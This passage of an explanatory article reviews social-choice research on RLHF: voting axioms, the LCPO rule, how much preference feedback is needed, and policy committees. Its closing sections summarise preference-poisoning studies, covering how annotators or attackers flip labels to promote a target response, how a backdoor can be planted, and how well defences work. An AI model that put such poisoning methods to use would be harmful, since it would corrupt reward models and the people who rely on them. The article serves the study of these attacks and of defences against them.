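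Pareto optimality still fails, as Ge and colleagues prove for every linear rule that uses only the majority relations. Their proof uses five voters and nine candidates with four features. Eight candidates are at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction along each of the four axes. The ninth, *c\**, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) and beats each of the others by a majority.

No θ can rank *c\** first, because its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four numbers in θ. That is less than the largest absolute value among those numbers, which is the reward of one of the eight other candidates. So the rule must put some candidate above *c\**. For each candidate it could put there, the researchers found a set of five voters who all prefer *c\** to that candidate, and these sets all produce the same majority relations. A rule that uses only those relations cannot distinguish between the sets,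 so for at least one of them it overrides a unanimous preference.

### A rule that satisfies both axioms

Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO). It starts from the Copeland score, the number of other candidates that a candidate beats by a majority, and then fills the ranking from the top:

1. List every pair on which all voters agree. The final ranking must respect these pairs.
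2. For first place, try the candidates in order of Copeland score. Take the first one that some θ can rank first while respecting the unanimous pairs.
3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

Each attempt is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The task is to find a θ with θ · *x_a* ≥ θ · *x_b* + 1 for every pair in which *a* must be above *b*. The 1 rules out ties, and it excludes no ranking because θ can always be scaled up. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

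In the six-candidate example, the Copeland scores range from 5 for *a* to 0 for *c*. The ranking by these scores is attainable, so LCPO outputs it, with *c′* above *c*.

A more involved example in the paper's appendix has three voters and three features. Six candidates lie on the axes at distance 1 from the origin, and a seventh, *a\**, is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Again *a\** beats every other candidate by a majority but cannot be ranked first. In a hand calculation of LCPO, *a\** fails the test for first place, and the candidate with the next highest score, at (1, 0, 0), passes it. Then *a\** takes second place, and the others follow in order of their scores. This ranking is the same as one of the three voters'.

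LCPO satisfies Pareto optimality by construction. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency because, when a ranking that matches every majority is attainable, the Copeland scores reproduce it. It also satisfies majority consistency, so a candidate that more than half of the voters rank first comes first. Finally, it satisfies winner monotonicity, so the winner still wins if a voter moves it up.

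But LCPO lacks separability, which requires that a rule giving two groups of voters the same ranking also give that ranking to the combined group. In the paper's counterexample, LCPO ranks *a* first and *b* second for each group, but ranks *b* first when the groups are pooled. So two regions could get the same ranking from their own data and a different one from the combined data. Ge and colleagues also studied the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters. Its linear version is separable but violates Pareto optimality, and requiring it to follow voters' unanimous preferences between pairs makes it lose separability.

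The model assumes that voters submit complete rankings, which nobody could do for thousands of responses. LCPO requires only the majority's preference in each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both by sampling. Unanimity is harder to estimate than majorities because, although one dissenting answer rules it out, no sample can prove that every voter outside the sample agrees.

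The researchers stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to "outperform" existing RLHF methods. They offer a framework for comparing methods and did not train a chatbot with LCPO. In a short summary with the same title, Micha (2025) went a little further, writing that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when people's preferences differ.

### Is the linear model too simple?

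One objection is that the Pareto failure comes from the limited reward model. If the model can give each response any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons that a response wins against randomly chosen alternatives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed this for RLHF, and the result has older roots in statistics. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares four authors with the 2024 paper, gives a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

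This ranking is Pareto optimal because if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, then *a* beats *b* and does at least as well as *b* against every other response.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Across all five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people put blue first. This could be a reasonable compromise, since nobody puts red last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable responses, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

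The result changes again when developers replace individual answers with a majority vote before fitting, which Halpern and colleagues report many already do. They also report that this produces the Copeland ranking when scores are unrestricted. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates such basic axioms. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Xiao, Shi and colleagues satisfy both axioms by weighting the loss by majorities, but only when rewards are unrestricted.

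Ge and colleagues reply that unrestricted rewards are impractical, because if every response has its own independent score, the scores of old responses can't be used to predict the score of a new one. Any usable reward model has to link its scores through shared parameters, and those links cause the failure.

But real reward models are much richer than a linear function, so Hollender and Kraiczy examined whether richer models avoid the problem. They prove that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the parameters.

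The polynomial proof uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 candidates for degree *d*, or 112 for degree 10. These give enough disputed comparisons to determine the whole polynomial, so it can't be adjusted to rank a nearby pair correctly, even though everyone agrees on that pair. Because the example is built after the degree is chosen, the theorem shows that every fixed degree fails on some data. It doesn't show how often a large model fails on ordinary data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

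They also found that better data can help. Each comparison gives a difference between the feature lists of the two responses. If these differences are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length, a linear reward fitted with a suitable loss, including Bradley-Terry, is Pareto optimal as long as at least two voters have different directions. The guarantee also covers unseen comparisons. Evenly spread directions are not enough on their own, because the Bradley-Terry fit can still fail when the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more. The theorem assumes perfectly uniform coverage, and no one has yet estimated how much real data would come close enough.

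Pairwise majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If there are two kinds of voter, the axiom requires the reward to completely follow whichever kind is in the majority, even if the split is 51 to 49, when many people would prefer something in between.

### Does unanimity matter in practice?

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that complete agreement becomes unlikely as the number of raters grows. They think Pareto optimality matters more when the voters are a few written principles that guide the comparisons, as in Constitutional AI. A violation would then mean giving a higher reward to a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another. The six-candidate example has only two kinds of voter, so it applies to this case directly. Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom for ordinary raters too, because a rule that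 violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus.

The axioms concern only the order of the rewards, but the effect on a chatbot depends on the size of the gaps between them. In the standard formula, ideal training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. The gap of 0.004 in the example would change the odds by about 4 percent at β = 10 and by about 50 percent at β = 100. Errors this small are therefore mostly a concern when β is very high.

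In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues used real data to study how much linear rewards must change to satisfy both axioms. They add a correction, called slack, to each candidate's linear reward and use a linear program to find the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. This always gives an answer, whereas LCPO assumes that each voter's own ranking is linear and can fail to fill even first place when that isn't true.

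The program computes slack separately for each candidate, so slack is useless for a new response. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for the pairs it would get wrong on its own, and only the linear part is kept for use. That part is not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms.

They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. Groups of five people had each ranked four AI-written statements, and each trial used 500 of these groups. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each linear reward ranked against the voters.

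| Pairs | Bradley-Terry | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24 | 0.44 |
| Other majorities | 22.71 | 1.72 |
| All | 17.51 | 1.39 |

Violations fell by about 92 percent in relative terms. The 16.12% reduction that the paper reports is the difference in percentage points. The figures also imply that all five voters agreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Bradley-Terry reversed about one in 45 of those pairs, and most of these reversals were avoidable, since another linear reward made far fewer.

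The comparison favours the new method because it was designed to reduce these violations and Bradley-Terry was not. The test also used the pairs the rewards were fitted to, so it doesn't show which reward would better predict people's views of new statements.

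## How much feedback is needed, and what false feedback does

Voting rules such as LCPO need to know which option the majority prefers in every pair, but annotators answer only a few questions each, and some may lie. Vorobeychik and his co-authors have studied both problems, beginning with how much one can learn from a single honest person.

### One person's preferences

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) also assumes linear utilities, with nonnegative feature weights that add up to 1. The goal might be to predict a person's answers to new comparisons or to recover the weights. Recovering the weights is harder because people with different weights may agree on every comparison that comes up.

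If the comparisons arrive at random and the person never makes a mistake, the number of comparisons needed to predict the person's choices grows only in proportion to the number of features. But no amount of data guarantees recovery of the weights. If one option in every pair is better on all the features, everyone picks it whatever their weights, so the answers give no information about the weights.

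Surprisingly, mistakes in the feedback can help. Suppose one option in a pair is ahead by 0.9 on the first feature and by 0.1 on the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with weights 0.2 and 0.8 picks it 56 percent of the time, and someone with weights 0.8 and 0.2 picks it 68 percent. The error rate therefore reveals the weights, provided that the pairs in the data differ in enough directions and the Bradley-Terry model describes the errors correctly.

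Noise makes prediction harder. If all the pairs are nearly tied, the answers are close to coin flips, and the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Ge and colleagues show that under Bradley-Terry and similar noise, prediction becomes efficient again if the options are spread out enough that near ties are rare.

A learner who can choose the questions can recover the weights with or without noise. With two features, the only unknown is the first weight, *w*. To test whether *w* is greater than *c*, the learner asks the person to choose between an option with features (1 − *c*, 0) and one with features (0, *c*). The person prefers the first exactly when *w* is greater than *c*. The learner starts at *c* = 1/2 and each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow *w* to an interval about 0.001 wide. With *m* features and a permitted error of ε,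 the method takes on the order of *m* log(√*m*/ε) questions.

If the answers are noisy, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Under Bradley-Terry noise, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many repeats. The proof treats the repeats as independent, but a person would remember the question. The learner must also be able to construct an option with any desired features, which is much easier for a list of numbers than for a paragraph of text.

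### One question per voter, or two

Learning about a population doesn't require asking each person many questions. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), Ge, Halpern and colleagues keep the linear model of the axioms paper, with each voter's θ scaled to length 1. A comparison is represented by a direction *q*, the first option's features minus the second's, and the voter prefers the first option when θ · *q* is positive.

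One comparison per voter, in a random direction, is enough to find the average θ. Each voter prefers the first option in the half of all directions that lie on the side of their own θ, and the average of those directions points along that θ. So the designer averages the directions in which voters preferred the first option, counting the others as zero, and rescales the result. The average θ gives the average utility of every option, and therefore the option with the highest total utility.

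The average does not measure how far apart the voters are. The two populations below, simplified from an example in the paper, have the same average.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' vectors | half (1, 0), half (−1, 0) | half (0, 1), half (0, −1) |
| Average vector | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Share preferring the first option in any single comparison without ties | 50% | 50% |
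| Utility of an option at (1, 0) | 1 for half, −1 for half | 0 for everyone |
| Voters who give the same answer in directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | all | none |
| Voters with a strong preference in direction (1, 0) | half | none |

An option at (1, 0) divides population A and leaves population B indifferent, but one ordinary comparison per voter cannot distinguish the two populations, whichever options are compared. Ge and colleagues prove that the whole distribution of voters can be identified from either two comparisons per voter or one graded comparison, in which voters also report whether their preference is strong. The graded method can fail at certain exceptional thresholds for "strong".

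With two questions per voter, a designer can choose the option with the best average utility minus a penalty for spread. This takes more voters than using average utility alone. According to the paper's bounds, halving the error takes four times as many voters for average utility and sixteen times as many for the penalised version. Estimating finer details of the distribution soon takes too many voters to be practical. For the fourth moment, which describes the tails, the bound on the number of voters grows with the square of the number of features *d* if each voter answers four questions, but with the fourteenth power of *d* + 1 if each answers two.

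All these results assume that voters' utilities are linear in the features and that the designer can pose a comparison in any direction, by finding a prompt and two responses whose features differ in just that way. Ge and colleagues present the second assumption as a theoretical upper limit and leave engineers to generate such pairs. A simpler obstacle is that preference datasets usually drop the annotators' identities. Asking each person two questions doesn't help unless developers record which answers came from the same person.

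### What rankings leave out

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, three of the same researchers, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion a year earlier in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2026, first released in 2025). They study voters who rank a fixed set of candidates, and measure a voting rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total utility to the total utility of the candidate the rule chooses.

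For example, suppose candidate *a* has features (1, 0) and candidate *b* has features (0, 1). Of 100 voters, 51 have weights (0.51, 0.49) and 49 have weights (0, 1). The majority elects *a*, whose total utility is about 26, while *b*'s is about 74, so the ratio is about 2.8. If the 51 voters had weights (1, 0) instead, they would submit the same rankings, but *a* would be the better choice. No rule that uses only the rankings can distinguish the two cases.

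Ge and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of any randomized rule grows at least as fast as √*d*, and they give a rule that achieves this rate. For rules without randomness, the lower bound is of order *d*², and they propose one that guarantees distortion of at most order *d*³. That rule finds the candidate with the highest value on each feature, then elects the one that most voters prefer to the others.

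The proof starts from the fact that every voter puts a weight of at least 1/*d* on some feature. If the candidates are varied enough to represent every voter, the best candidate on that feature has a value of at least 1/*d* there, so the voter's favourite finalist is worth at least 1/*d*² to that voter. There are at most *d* finalists, so the winner is the favourite of at least 1/*d* of the *n* voters. Its total utility is therefore at least *n*/*d*³, and no candidate can exceed *n*. With ten features this guarantees only a thousandth of the best possible total, but the bound doesn't worsen as candidates are added, which matters for chatbots because they have an almost unlimited number of possible responses.

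The few-query result is consistent with these limits because it gives the designer more information. Rankings of *a* and *b* cannot show how strongly the 51 voters prefer *a*. A designer free to pose any comparison could ask them to choose between 0.9 units of the first feature and one unit of the second. Voters with weights (0.51, 0.49) would choose the second, while voters with weights (1, 0) would still choose the first. The guarantees also differ in form, since *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* bounds the difference from the best average utility, while distortion is a ratio, which can be large even when that difference is small.

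### Keeping several policies

If people differ enough, any single choice will suit some of them badly. In *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025), Ge, Lanier and colleagues train several policies (rules for choosing actions) so that most tasks have at least one that handles them well. Their method, PACMAN, groups tasks by their numerical descriptions and trains one policy per group.

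PACMAN groups tasks differently from standard clustering. In the paper's example, a robot has five tasks, each of which is to run within 1 of a target speed. The targets are 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100. A standard method that makes two groups by minimising squared distances puts 100 in one group and the other four speeds, which average 16, in the other. Policies for speeds of 16 and 100 succeed on only one of the five tasks. PACMAN is designed to cover as many tasks as possible, and policies for speeds of 11 and 21 cover four.

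The researchers tested committees of three policies on simulated robots, letting each method adapt briefly to new tasks. When a two-legged "cheetah" had to run at varying speeds, PACMAN's average score was −54, compared with −138 for the best of the other methods (0 would be perfect). When a humanoid had to move in varying directions, PACMAN scored 2,087 and the best alternative 1,706. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, PACMAN succeeded 60 percent of the time and the best alternative 44 percent, after training on 30 tasks and testing on 20 others, over three random seeds.

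In these adaptation tests, PACMAN tries each policy on the new task and keeps the best. In the tests without adaptation, the researchers picked the best-performing policy for PACMAN, which gives it an advantage over methods with only one policy. PACMAN also needs a numerical description of each task. For Meta-World, the researchers got one by running a short text about the task through a language model, but they say it is unclear how to do this in general.

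None of the tasks involved human preferences, though Ge and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could show a few different answers and let the user choose. The method achieves its coverage by excluding outliers, such as the target speed of 100. If the tasks represented people's preferences, the people with the most unusual ones might get no suitable policy.

### False answers

The answers discussed so far have been honest, though noisy. Vorobeychik's work on dishonest answers goes back to a 2016 paper with Bo Li, Yining Wang and Aarti Singh on recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from other people's ratings. They studied how an attacker could corrupt those predictions by poisoning the ratings.

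*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to reward models. The attacker can flip a limited number of answers but cannot change the options. The attacker could be someone who signs up as an annotator, opens fake accounts, bribes annotators or infects their devices with malware. The goal is to make the reward model score a chosen target above or below other options. The researchers made the attacker's task hard by promoting the option that the clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

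They tested the attacks on simulated robots, Atari games, Amazon product reviews and data about the harmfulness of chatbot answers. The table gives results for the best promotion attack on each. Success is the share of comparisons that the target wins.

| Data | Answers flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (LLaMA-7B) | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews | 5% | 100% |
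| Robot: Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
| Robot: Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Robots: Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The chatbot result is the most alarming, since 0.3 percent of 30,000 pairs is about 90 answers. Because training was expensive, it comes from one run, while the other experiments used five. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset, which repeats the same few prompts and responses many times, so an attacker can find many comparisons involving something close to the target. A more varied dataset might be harder to poison.

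The damage carried over to the chatbot. When trained on the clean reward model, the chatbot gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1 percent of the time. With 1 percent of answers flipped, it gave that response 93 percent of the time, and with 5 percent flipped, 99 percent. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely fell, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

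Checking answers by hand would not reliably reveal false feedback. An expert can read a spam message that someone labeled harmless and correct the label, but when someone says they prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, there is no correct label to compare it with. A false preference looks just like an unusual sincere one, so a filter that removes strange answers may also remove the sincere preferences of a minority.

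Wu and colleagues tried existing defences that remove anomalous data, remove the comparisons that the model fits worst, or add randomness to the labels. On the chatbot data, none of the defences they tried had a significant effect, even with only 0.3 percent of answers flipped. On other data, adding randomness usually worked best. With 10 percent of answers flipped in the Amazon reviews data, it cut the success of promotion attacks from 100 to about 60 percent, and of demotion attacks to about 40 percent.

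Wu and colleagues suggest using many annotators who each label a little, which would limit the damage any one of them could do. One open safety dataset has about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could corrupt nearly 6 percent of it. Using more annotators would fit well with asking each voter only one or two questions, but it would help less if an attacker could open many accounts. Wu and colleagues also suggest getting many answers to each question and taking the majority, but this discards the information about disagreement that the few-query method is meant to recover.

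*RLHFPoison* (2023), which Vorobeychik co-wrote, attacked language models of up to 13 billion parameters in a similar way. It tried only a basic filter as a defence and called defence a challenging open problem.

### Newer defences

Other researchers have since looked for better protection. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) also found that detecting poisoned preferences was ineffective, but reported that training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack. *SAFER* (2025) uses features inside the reward model that people can interpret to find and clean suspect comparisons.

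What the attacker can do also matters. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), theoretical work shows that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them. But *SAFER* cites an experiment in which adding 0.5 percent of poisoned data planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents the most developed defence against flipped answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simplified, log-linear version of DPO, flipping an answer shifts that comparison's contribution to training by a fixed amount that depends on how different the two responses are. The defender can therefore calculate in advance which flips would do the most harm. The method removes the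 *K* comparisons with the greatest potential impact, or gives them less weight, without trying to identify the false ones.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker who flips at most *K* answers can move the trained model from the one clean data would have produced. The limit assumes that training stays within a bounded region. It fails if the attacker flips more than *K* answers, but if the defender sets *K* too high, the method throws away good data.

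They tested the defence with 30 percent of 160,000 answers flipped. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact comparisons, removing them reduced the distance to the clean model from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for the defence, because it deletes the same comparisons that the attacker chose. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, the best version reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for a similar method that kept all the data. With smaller attacks, the defence can do more harm than good. It therefore offers little protection against the 0.3 percent attack on the chatbot data, and a measure of overall distance could miss an attack that promotes a single response.
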